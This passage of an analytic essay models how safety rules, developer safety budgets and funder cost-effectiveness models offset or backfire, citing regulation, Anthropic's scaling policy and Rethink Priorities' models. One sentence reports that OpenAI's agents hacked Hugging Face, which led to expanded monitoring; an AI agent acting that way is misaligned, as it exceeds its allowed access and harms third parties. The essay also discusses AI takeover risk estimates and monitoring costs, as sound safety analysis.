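where *K* is the total at which more training would cost the firm more than it saved in accidents. Suppose *K* is 100. If the provider contributes 40, each firm adds 60, and if the provider contributes 70, each firm adds 30.

A minimum standard never lowers total safety work in this model. If the standard applies to the firms' finished products and is below *K*, nothing changes, because the firms already exceed it. If it is above *K*, total safety work rises at least to the standard, and the provider contributes at least as much as before.

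A standard that binds only the provider can fail to increase total safety work, though. If a regulator makes the provider raise its contribution from 40 to 70, the firms cut theirs by 30 and the total stays at 100. This is complete crowding out, with an offset share of 1 measured in safety work. If the regulator requires 120, the firms do nothing and the total is 120. The gross effect is then 80, the net effect is 20 and the offset share is 0.75. A funder who pays for extra safety training at the provider can expect a similar offset if the provider's customers would otherwise have done the work.

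Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer's result to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. Laufer's specialist, when unregulated, adds the same amount of safety however safe the model it receives, so a model maker that does less gets a less safe product and loses revenue. A weak standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms make up the difference even without a standard, so a weak one doesn't change the model maker's incentive to do less.

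The other reason is the timing of the negotiations. The companies in Laufer's model fix their shares before either invests, so the model maker can leave work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, a firm that has to do more safety work gains less from the AI and pays a lower fee. A long contract with a fixed revenue share is closer to Laufer's model, while fees renegotiated for each new AI model are closer to Tsoy's.

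Tsoy's provider can't always earn enough from the market to justify investing in safety. Suppose another unit of safety work would cost it $5 and save each of ten firms $1, and its fees capture 30% of those savings. It would earn only $3 from work worth $10 to the firms, so it wouldn't do it. The firms would gain if they all paid for the work, but they negotiate separately. Strict standards can also reduce profits so much that firms stop using the AI or the provider leaves the market.

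Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. For disasters that would mostly harm others, *K* might be close to zero, and crowding out would then offset little of the effect of a standard for the provider.

### Whether rules drive AI development abroad

Companies often warn that strict rules in one country will drive AI development to countries with laxer ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites several such warnings, including one from OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 that the company might leave the EU. In an April 2025 submission to the British government about copyright, OpenAI argued that investment in AI infrastructure is possible only where the law clearly supports it.

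A safety rule could drive no company abroad and still lose part of its benefit as users switch to foreign models. OpenAI (2025) made a related argument to the White House in March, saying that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their AI laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. It asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. Abiri reads the argument as a warning that development will move to countries with little oversight, but OpenAI describes rivals gaining while American companies stay where they are. An estimator needs separate terms for companies relocating and users switching.

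Abiri replies that the warnings exaggerate how much regulation slows companies down and how lax other countries are. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Europe's weakness in technology has more to do with shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than with its digital laws. Good rules can also speed companies up. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, the firms got to market 40% faster than through the standard process.

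The finance example is weak evidence about AI, partly because firms that joined the program may have been better prepared than others. China also dropped a broad licensing requirement from its draft AI rules, and most of its leading models later cleared the approval process within weeks. Abiri accepts that bad rules slow companies down, and cites American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

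Abiri also argues that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety rules. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. But short leads also support the companies' case, because even a short delay could let a rival that is only months behind overtake them.

### What anyone has measured

No one has measured how often safety rules cause AI development to move between countries. The closest figures cover startups of all kinds that moved for any reason. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.3–4.3% of European startups with venture capital relocated, compared with 0.3–0.5% of similar startups without it. Of the venture-backed startups that moved, 97% kept some operations at home. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups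 and scaleups* (2025) cites a figure of about 10% for scaleups, or startups that have begun to grow quickly. About 85% of the scaleups that relocated went to the United States. In the bank's own survey, summarized in Portugal Global's *Why innovative startups and scaleups relocate from the EU*, founders gave easier access to venture capital and large markets as reasons for moving, along with more favorable regulation.

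Estimates of relocation caused specifically by regulation are less reliable. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, a figure that combines actual moves with possible ones. Encompass' *Europe's AI overregulation* gives an informal count of 136 startups that left Europe within 18 months because of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It doesn't give the number that stayed, so readers can't calculate the share that left.

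The best data on the most advanced models cover where companies release them, not where they develop them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and regulators couldn't yet enforce them.

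Release decisions matter because a rule can cover every model sold in a country. A company can't escape such a rule by moving its headquarters, but it can stop selling in that country and offer the model elsewhere without the required safeguards.

Suppose a national rule would cut the risk from a country's developers by a fifth if they all stayed. If developers responsible for 4.3% of that risk moved abroad and dropped the required measures, the offset share would be 0.043. Their move would cancel the rule's whole benefit only if they became more than five times as dangerous as before.

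But the rate for startups may be a poor guide, because a few large companies develop most of the leading models. If one of five equally risky developers left, the offset share would be 0.2. A rule with a gross effect of 2 points would then have a net effect of 1.6 points, less than the 1.8 points from a technical project with no offset. At the startup rate, the rule's net effect would be 1.91 points, and it would remain the better choice.

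## Choosing safety measures within a developer's limited budget

A company that adopts a new safety measure, voluntarily or because a law requires it, may drop another to make room for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which Buck Shlegeris published in June 2026, offers a way to think about such choices. In the model, a developer has a safety budget, which is the limited amount of usefulness it will give up for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Shlegeris gives several definitions of usefulness. One is the developer's speed compared with how fast it would go if it ignored the danger from its own AI, so a measure that slows all its work by 20% would use up some of the budget.

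Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same beliefs and values as the person who wants more safety but can't delay much, perhaps because a dangerous rival is a year behind. Other developers care less about the risks but make concessions to people who worry about them. In the simplest case, valuable employees threaten to quit, the developer agrees to make changes up to a fixed total burden, and the employees choose the changes.

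### Three measures and a fixed budget

Suppose a developer will accept a 10% slowdown and can choose among three hypothetical safety measures. It has to adopt each one fully or not at all, and their effects on the risk of catastrophe add up.

| Measure | Slowdown | Fall in risk | Fall in risk per 1% of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 4% | 2.0 points | 0.50 points |
| Better security | 6% | 2.4 points | 0.40 points |
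| Staged release | 10% | 3.0 points | 0.30 points |

The developer chooses testing and security, which together use up the budget and lower risk by 4.4 points. It rejects staged release, the single measure that lowers risk the most.

Now suppose researchers make staged release twice as effective, so that it lowers risk by 6.0 points. That is more than the 4.4 points that testing and security achieve together, so the developer switches to staged release. If it had added staged release and kept the other two, risk would have fallen by another 6.0 points, which is the gross effect. The net effect of switching is 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6 points, so the offset share is about 0.73. This is a kind of crowding out, even though the developer gives up as much for safety as before.

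A developer that always picks the best set of measures is never worse off for having a new option, so displacement alone can't push the offset share above 1, but a legal requirement can. If a regulator required the original version of staged release and the developer kept to its 10% budget, it would have to drop testing and security. Risk would then rise by 1.4 points, for an offset share of about 1.47. If the developer instead accepted a 14% slowdown and kept the testing, the requirement would lower risk by 0.6 points. An estimator therefore has to consider how much other safety work the developer will drop to meet a requirement.

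### Cheaper techniques or a larger budget

In the model, there are two ways to help. Researchers can improve safety techniques so that the developer gets more safety from the same budget, or advocates can persuade the developer to increase the budget. The size of the budget also affects which research is most valuable. The table shows how much each of three projects would lower risk in the example.

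| Research project | With a 10% budget | With a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Make security twice as effective | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Make staged release twice as effective | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Halve the cost of staged release | 0.6 points | 0 points |

Research on security is the best project when the budget is 10%. At 20%, the developer has room for all three measures, so a better version of staged release displaces nothing and becomes the best project. Making staged release less time-consuming would then only free time that the developer might spend on capability. Raising the budget from 10% to 20% without any new research would lower risk by 3.0 points, more than any of the projects could at 10%.

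The two approaches can also make each other more valuable. With a 15% budget, the best choice is testing and staged release, which lower risk by 5.0 points, a gain of 0.6. Halving the cost of staged release at the original budget also gains 0.6. But doing both lets the developer afford all three measures, for a gain of 3.0 points rather than the 1.2 expected from adding the separate gains. Choosing measures in order of cost-effectiveness also fails at the 15% budget, because the developer would buy testing and security and have too little left for staged release, although testing and staged release would lower risk more.

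Gooen (2026) suggests in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers may be able to afford very expensive measures if they use them only on tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1% of the total. If all tasks cost the same, doubling the cost of these tasks would raise total costs by less than 1%. An estimator who assumes this selective use would rank research on such measures much higher than one who assumes developers must use them on every task. But developers would have to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance, and any they missed would get no extra protection.

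Nobody has measured how much a larger budget would reduce risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The cooperative scenario also includes government support and slower development, so the gap reflects far more than one company's budget. Someone who accepts these estimates should expect a much smaller reduction in risk from persuading a single developer to increase its safety budget.

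Safety budgets can grow quickly after an incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, puts the computing power needed for expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and accepted "great cost and delays" to make its research systems more secure. An estimator who had assumed a small, fixed budget would probably have ruled out these measures.

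Shlegeris still thinks that a few people inside AI companies could reduce risk considerably with techniques that require few resources. But he has become less enthusiastic about relying on this approach and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that taking the companies' perspective made him think too much about what people with little influence can do.

### Displacement at Anthropic

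Anthropic's experience suggests that displacement happens in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the company's new safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a handful of security measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks the company became better at security as a result, but worries that it neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of threats. He also warns that demanding commitments can divert safety staff from their top priorities to compliance work. He would rather aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain."

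The old policy also seems to have enlarged the safety budget. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models wouldn't have become as resistant to certain jailbreaks without something very much like that policy, because the work needed help from busy people all over the company. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Settling that would require knowing what those people would otherwise have done.

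Some of the old policy's later requirements called for far greater sacrifices than Anthropic was willing to make. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet them in time except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's work almost as severely. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant danger threshold would have triggered those requirements. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. GovAI points out that such an incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. A commitment that looks like a large investment in safety can therefore make risk assessments less reliable without adding much safety.

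### Measuring what safety costs

The best set of measures can change if the estimated slowdown from just one of them is wrong. Suppose better security slows the developer by 8% in ordinary use, rather than the 6% measured in a laboratory test. Testing and security together would then exceed the 10% budget, and the best choice would be staged release alone, which lowers risk by 3.0 points. A developer that discovered the overrun too late and dropped testing would lower risk by only 2.4 points.

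*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring the tradeoff between safety and performance in a setting as close as possible to real deployment. The paper explains that developers often have to settle on a single design because supporting several would be too expensive or complicated. For example, an AI agent's requests for approval before every important action may be a minor inconvenience in a short trial but become a burden for someone who has to answer them all day.

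Shah and colleagues also want researchers to expand the Pareto frontier, which consists of the designs that no alternative beats on both safety and performance. In their section on design, this typically means improving the performance of a safe design, though they also value making a high-performing design safer. Occasionally a change improves both safety and performance, and so needs no safety budget.

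Researchers have also found that the apparent loss of performance from making a model safer depends on how they measure it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, concludes that safety training can reduce performance under particular training and test procedures. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

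*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a theoretical rate at which safety trades off against capability. It represents safety as a direction in the space of a model's internal states and capability as a set of directions in the same space. If the angle between them is *θ*, the rate is cos²*θ*, which is 0 at 90°, 0.25 at 60°, and 1 when the safety direction lies entirely within the span of the capability directions. Young applies similar reasoning to tradeoffs between safety goals. The result assumes that models represent these properties linearly, and a developer would still have to translate the rate into lost speed or sales.

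A safety measure's inconvenience also counts against it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general capabilities. The technique it proposes adds synthetic text to a developer's existing training data and needs no new algorithms. An estimator who considered only computing power would miss this advantage over a technique that required engineers to rebuild their systems.

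### Risk from other developers

A larger safety budget isn't always better. In an appendix, Shlegeris gives alternative definitions in which safety is the chance that the developer's own misaligned AI doesn't cause a catastrophe and usefulness is the chance that nobody else causes one. The reasoning is that a careful developer that stays ahead may be able to prevent harm by others, so slowing down can reduce safety as well as cost money. The values in the table are invented and assume that the two kinds of catastrophe can't both happen, so their probabilities can be added.

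| Slowdown for safety | Risk from the developer's own AI | Risk from everyone else | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 12% |

A developer that weighed both risks correctly would choose a 20% slowdown. If a campaign persuaded it to accept 30%, its own AI would become 1 point safer, but the risk from everyone else would rise by 2.5 points, giving an offset share of 2.5. A commenter on the post concluded more generally that someone who cares equally about both risks should help such a developer only by improving its safety techniques, because a larger safety budget would be counterproductive.

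Suppose a better technique halved the risk from the developer's own AI at every speed. With a 20% slowdown, total risk would fall to 8.5%, but the developer could lower it to 8% by cutting the slowdown to 10%, where its own AI adds 3 points and everyone else adds 5. Someone who looked only at the developer's own AI would see risk fall from 4% to 3% instead of 2%, and would report an offset share of 0.5. When both risks are counted, the gross effect is 2 points, the net effect is 2.5 points and the offset share is −0.25.

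Evidence about the danger can help a reasonable developer even without a new technique. Suppose the developer's own AI is equally likely to carry no risk or twice the risk in the table. Without knowing which, the developer would choose a 20% slowdown and face an average total risk of 10.5%. If it could find out, it would go at full speed in the harmless case, where the total risk is 4%, and still choose the 20% slowdown in the dangerous case, where the total risk is 14.5%. The average would fall to 9.25%.

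The commenter nevertheless favored larger safety budgets, because in practice leading companies create too much risk from their own AI compared with the risk they prevent elsewhere. If they gave a little more weight to total risk, they would mostly make their own systems safer, and might accept slightly more risk from others. In the table, this is like moving a developer from a 10% slowdown to 20%, which cuts its own risk by 2 points and adds 1.5 elsewhere. The offset share is 0.75, but total risk still falls by 0.5 points.

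This is a judgment about how companies behave, not a measurement, and the commenter accepted that it could change. For example, a company might one day be so reluctant to hand work over to AI systems that it leaves the world more exposed to others' mistakes. Companies also have an obvious interest in believing that their rivals are the greater danger. Karnofsky thinks that some developers close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity, which is a good reason to doubt the value of slowing down alone. But every developer can make that argument, including those that are less careful than their rivals.

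If a developer is reasonable, even advances in capability can lead to more safety work. Shlegeris reasons that the faster a developer is already advancing, the less it may gain from extra speed, so it can give up more speed for safety. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. Still, an estimator who counts a capabilities externality entirely as harm assumes that the developer puts none of the gain into safety.

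### When other people choose the measures

Cost-effectiveness predicts what a developer will adopt only if the people pressing for safety know which measures work and can choose among them. Shlegeris thinks they often won't. A company that wants to calm employees whose opinions are poorly considered will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them. A company that fears outside risk assessors will concentrate on problems those assessors can explain convincingly to their audience. Legislators must choose measures in advance and favor ones outsiders can verify, and company lobbyists may then change the details.

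A law that simply capped the annual risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, since companies would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts it would work. He expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would take much more drastic action than setting a cap. If a company satisfied such a law, he would suspect its risk assessment was wrong.

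Some developers distinguish legal requirements from their own safety practices. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its work fits rules in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. An estimator could treat the legally required measures as fixed and apply the budget model to the rest.

When outsiders choose the measures, Shlegeris recommends judging proposals by how much effort it would take to get a company to adopt them. That depends partly on the burden on the company, but also on how easy the measure is to explain, who happens to like it and whether anyone can check compliance. Suppose one measure would slow a developer by 2% and lower risk by 1 point, but it is hard to explain, so a campaign for it has a 20% chance of success. A more popular measure would slow the developer by 8% and lower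 risk by 1.5 points, and a campaign for it has a 50% chance. The first measure lowers risk far more for each percent of slowdown, but a campaign for it would lower risk by only 0.2 points in expectation, compared with 0.75 for the popular one.

Displacement could reverse that ranking again. If the developer paid for the popular measure by dropping others that lowered risk by 1.1 points, the two campaigns would be equally valuable. If the dropped measures lowered risk by more than that, the campaign for the cheap measure would be better. Shlegeris also prefers techniques that still work when a company adopts them halfheartedly, because a developer that only wants to satisfy its critics has little reason to make them succeed.

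## Rethink Priorities' model and the chance of doing harm

Most of the calculations so far begin with an identified response, such as a developer speeding up development or dropping another safety measure. An estimator who can't tell which responses will occur can still allow for them by giving a project some probability of doing harm. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies where charitable money does the most good, did this in the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023. The model covers projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction, and measures them all in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life.

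### Simulating success, failure and backfire

A user of the model gives a range of plausible values for each input, such as a project's cost. The model then runs 150,000 simulations, each time drawing a new value from every range and randomly determining whether the project works. A project to reduce AI risk might prevent a catastrophe, make no difference, or cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The team simulated failures, instead of multiplying each result by the chance of success, so that users could see how often a project achieves nothing or does harm.

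The model comes with default inputs for several invented projects. For an AI misalignment "megaproject" with a budget of $8–28 billion, users reported these defaults:

- There is a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect.
- If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad.
- A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one would have been.

The project therefore has a 1.89% chance of lowering the risk, a 0.81% chance of raising it, and a 97.3% chance of leaving it unchanged. In one user's run with these defaults, more than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect. This share is higher than 97.3% because a project can change the risk of a catastrophe without changing whether one happens. In most simulations there is no catastrophe with or without the project, and in some there is a catastrophe either way.

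Some commenters found the defaults too pessimistic, and one thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that if alignment is very hard, money may not solve it, however much is spent, and if it is easy, others will probably solve it anyway. It added that even a good solution would face political obstacles. But it also conceded that billions of dollars would probably "shake things up," so the chance of some effect should perhaps be higher and the chance that the effect is good lower. If the chance of some effect were 10% and the chance that the effect is good were 60%, the project's expected benefit would almost triple, but its chance of doing harm would rise from 0.81% to 4%.

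### How much the chance of harm subtracts

Let *e* be the chance of any effect, *q* the chance that an effect is harmful, *B* the benefit if the project succeeds, and *h* the size of the harm as a multiple of that benefit. Then:

expected effect = *e* × *B* × (1 − *q* − *q* × *h*)

With the defaults, the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.61. If the bad outcomes had no effect instead of doing harm, it would be 0.70, so the possibility of harm lowers the expected benefit by about 13%. The table shows the results for other sizes of harm, assuming a project that would cut the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points if it succeeded.

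| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | Expected fall in risk | Share of expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.033 points | 13% |
| 1 | 0.022 points | 43% |
| 2 | 0.005 points | 86% |
| 2.33 | 0 points | 100% |
| 3 | −0.011 points | 129% |

The project is harmful on average if the harm is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times the benefit. The 97.3% chance of no effect brings every figure in the middle column closer to zero but can't change its sign.

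Users have described the last default both as harm 30% as large as the benefit and as a 30% increase in the probability of extinction. If extinction had a probability of 10% and a successful project cut it by 1 percentage point, the second reading would mean a harm of 3 percentage points, and the project would be harmful on average. The first reading is much more likely to be correct. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a talk about the team's work, describes a companion analysis in which the same kind of input is the size of a bad effect relative to a good one.

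An estimator can derive the model's inputs from offset shares. Suppose that responses will offset 0.2 of a project's gross effect with 70% probability and 1.3 of it with 30% probability. In the first case the project keeps 0.8 of its gross effect, and in the second it does harm equal to 0.3 of it. The expected net effect is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.47 of the gross effect. Entering the whole gross effect as the benefit would give 0.61, because this ignores the offsets in the first case.

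Harm can change how a project ranks before it makes the project's average effect negative. In the same user's run, the AI megaproject averted an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000. In the model, the standard that the charity evaluator GiveWell sets for programs it funds is 21. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the AI project's average would fall to about 101. It would drop below 21 once the harm was slightly more than twice the benefit, so a donor could prefer global health to an AI project that still reduced risk on average.

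### Why the simulated averages change sign

By default, the model counts effects over the next 1,000 years and assumes that people stay on Earth. Users can extend this period to include the settlement of other star systems. When they do, the average of 150,000 simulations varies between positive and negative across runs with the same inputs.

A commenter explained this with the example of a project that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. The project would prevent or cause extinction in only one or two of the 150,000 simulations, and the others would count as zero. The value of the future varies enormously between these decisive simulations. A civilization that spreads through space twice as fast fills eight times the volume in the same time, and small differences in growth become huge over tens of thousands of years. Suppose a run has three decisive simulations, worth +1,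 +20 and −500. Its average is negative only because the project backfired in the simulation with the most valuable future.

Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb is that if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs will have a negative average, because the most extreme value determines the sign. For the AI megaproject, the fraction depends on the size of the harm. If a bad effect changes the risk 30% as much as a good one, about 11% of the decisive simulations are harmful (0.09 out of 0.79), compared with 30% if the two effects are the same size.

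These swings come from running too few simulations and are not evidence that the project is harmful. Each set of inputs has one expected value, and the simulated average settles on it after billions of simulations. The commenter suggested that it would be faster to calculate the chance of preventing extinction directly and use all the simulations to estimate the value of the future. With either method, it remains uncertain whether 30% is the right chance of harm.

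### Why risk-averse weightings turn negative

A 1% chance of saving 100 lives has the same expected value as saving one life for certain. Many people would prefer the certain option, so the model also includes results for various kinds of risk aversion. For the AI megaproject, nearly all of these results were negative, and the lowest was −56 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 154 for someone indifferent to risk.

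Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. People who care most about avoiding the worst outcomes tend to favor work against extinction, unless it has too high a chance of making extinction more likely. Others want to be confident that their own money makes a positive difference, so they dislike projects that will probably do nothing, and harmful ones even more. A third group avoids bets when nobody knows the odds.

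In the companion analysis, by Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy, some projects had a 45% chance of doing harm if they had any effect. Even slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm gave these projects negative scores. Projects for which that chance of harm was only 10% could keep positive scores under slight to moderate aversion.

Weighted linear utility, one of the team's methods, shows how this happens. According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, a benefit gets a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the benefit grows, and a harm of the same size gets 2 minus that weight. Preventing extinction is such a large benefit that its weight can be close to 0, which puts the weight on causing extinction close to 2. With the default harm of 30%, the AI project's score turns negative once the weight on the benefit falls below about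 0.23, where the weighted benefit (0.70 × 0.23) roughly equals the weighted harm (0.09 × 1.77).

A simpler method in the same guide multiplies every harm by 5. The AI project's score is still positive with the default harm (0.70 − 5 × 0.09 = 0.25), but it falls to −0.80 if the harm is as large as the benefit.

A negative score of this kind means that someone with that attitude to risk would rather not fund the project, not that the project raises risk on average. A funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible has little reason to share the second attitude, the wish to make a difference personally. Suppose 100 donors each consider a different project with a 97.3% chance of no effect. Each donor will probably achieve nothing, but if the projects are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has an effect. Clatterbuck says she has become less inclined toward this attitude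 and much more averse to bets with unknown odds. She noticed that the estimated value of preventing extinction depended on whether a chance was one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and she had no information to tell her which it was.

Clatterbuck also ranks a few kinds of AI work by how acceptable they would be to risk-averse people, and stresses that the ranking is speculative. She puts governance and evaluations in the safest group. A pause in AI development is riskier, because it might let malicious actors get ahead, and designing new AI agents is the riskiest. In her view, a project's effects are generally easier to predict when it makes a limited change to a well-understood system, and harder when many people will react to it. By that principle, governance may belong in a riskier group, since Laufer and colleagues found that a weak safety standard can make a product less safe.

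### The model's successor in 2026

Rethink Priorities launched a new version of its model in 2026. It guides the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other charitable funds, and the Donor Compass, a tool that recommends how to divide donations based on a user's views. The model gives each fund a score that depends on moral views, attitudes to risk and how much the distant future counts.

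Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* compares two attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral donor averages all simulated outcomes. An "upside skeptical" donor distrusts the most optimistic ones, so outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile get full weight, but the weight falls to 10% at the 98.25th percentile, 1% at the 99th and zero by the 99.9th. The table shows the scores, in units of 10³⁰, for three funds that work on catastrophic risks.

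| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.5 |
| Nuclear | 11.1 | −0.5 |
| AI | 1.1 | −27.1 |

GiveWell's score falls only slightly, from 20,024 to 19,796, because few of its simulated outcomes are extreme. A skeptical donor with $10 million would therefore give it all to GiveWell, while a risk-neutral donor would give it all to the biosecurity fund.

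The scores also imply a minimum for the harm the model attributes to each fund. The skeptical weighting removes large benefits but leaves every harm in place, so the AI fund's simulated harms must total at least about 27 units. Its benefits exceed its harms by only 1.1 units, so the harms cancel at least 96% of the benefits. Increasing the harms by about 4% would make even the risk-neutral score negative. For the biosecurity and nuclear funds, the same calculation shows only that harms cancel at least about 4% of the benefits.

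The 96% is far higher than the 13% for the AI megaproject in the 2023 model, but this may be partly due to chance. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the estimates for each fund come from thousands to millions of simulations, while the earlier model needed billions before its long-run averages settled. A score is especially sensitive to a few extreme simulations when it is a small difference between two huge totals.

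Donors can also be unsure which attitude to take. In one example, a donor has 80% confidence in the skeptical view and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If the money is split in proportion to that confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million. If the model instead averages the scores, weighted by confidence, the biosecurity fund gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000.

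### What the models leave out

The 2023 model assigns a 30% chance of harm without modeling how the harm would happen. Rethink Priorities reasons only that a project that might reduce AI risk might also raise it. The defaults are the team's best guesses, and it told users to put "very little trust" in them. Without a mechanism, it is hard to tell how new evidence should change the 30%. For example, if Gan's offset share of 0.26 is right for competing developers, that is a reason to reduce the benefit of a successful project, but not necessarily to raise its chance of backfiring.

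The 2023 model also treats its inputs as independent. The team warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be "massively negative." Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000, and a project's harm would be as large as its benefit. With a 30% chance of harm in both cases, a project certain to have an effect has an expected value of about 200. If the chance of harm is instead 5% in the low-value future and 55% in the high-value one, the average is still 30%, but the expected value is about −50. Backfiring and rapid spread through space could be linked if safety projects backfire mainly by speeding up technology, since that might also speed up the settlement of space.

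The 2023 model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes but not other outcomes that might be as bad as extinction. Clatterbuck mentions a future in which people live miserably for a very long time under an AI dictatorship. A project that prevented extinction but made such a future more likely would appear purely beneficial in the model.

Both versions focus on a project's direct effects. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists indirect effects and interactions between funders among the 2026 model's omissions. A grant can attract new funders or crowd out existing ones, and the team has too little data on what those funders would otherwise have done. One recipient's mistake can also harm the prospects of others. Rethink Priorities considers this most relevant to AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same places.

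The 2026 model assumes that each additional dollar to a fund achieves less than the one before, but it doesn't distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of harm. By default, a project has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and an effect is 30% likely to be harmful. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the project's expected value halves when the chance of any effect falls to 1.35%, or when the chance that an effect is harmful rises to 40%. The overall chance of doing harm falls to 0.4% in the first case and rises to 1.1% in the second. A risk-averse donor would want to know which was happening.

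### When the chance of harm is a range

An estimator might put the chance of harm, if a project has an effect, between 20% and 60% instead of settling on 30%. The table shows the expected effect at each end of that range, as a multiple of the benefit, for a project that is certain to have an effect.

| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | 20% chance of harm | 60% chance of harm | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
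| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.22 | Positive |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | Undetermined |
| 3 | 0.20 | −1.40 | Undetermined |
| 5 | −0.20 | −2.60 | Negative |

Entering the range into a model like the one from 2023 would hide this doubt. If every value from 20% to 60% is equally likely, the average is 40%, and a project whose harm is as large as its benefit has an expected effect of 0.20. A commenter pointed out that a distribution over a probability always reduces to a single probability in this way, and Rethink Priorities agreed.

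Anthony DiGiovanni argues for using imprecise probabilities, which keep the whole range instead of a single number, because choosing 40% is arbitrary if the evidence doesn't favor it over 35% or 55%. Under a common rule for imprecise probabilities, one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. By this rule, when the harm is as large as the benefit, funding the project is neither better nor worse than not funding it.

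However, the ends of the range can be as arbitrary as a single estimate. If the possible harm and benefit are equal in size, a 20–49% range for the chance of harm supports the project and a 20–51% range doesn't, though hardly anyone could justify one range over the other. A funder also has to do something with the money, and the rule provides no way to choose what to do.

But a range of estimates can show which of two projects is better even when it doesn't show whether either does more good than harm. Suppose two AI safety projects could each do the same amount of good or an equal amount of harm, and the second is always 10 percentage points more likely to do harm. If the first project's chance of harm is between 20% and 60%, either project could be harmful on balance, but the first is better at every point in the range. An estimator who varied the two chances separately would miss this.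 A commenter raised a similar problem with the 2023 model. It draws new values for shared assumptions each time it evaluates a project, so it probably understates how confident users can be that one project is better than another.

The 2026 model represents doubt about the sign differently. Users can set a "cluelessness" factor between 0 and 1 for each future period, which reduces the weight of effects that might as easily be bad as good. A factor of 0.5 halves the estimated effect in that period, but no factor can turn a benefit into a harm. The factor may also leave the ranking unchanged. Even a factor of one in a million would leave a score of 10³¹ far above GiveWell's 20,000, so in that example GiveWell would rank higher only if the factor for the distant future were almost exactly zero.

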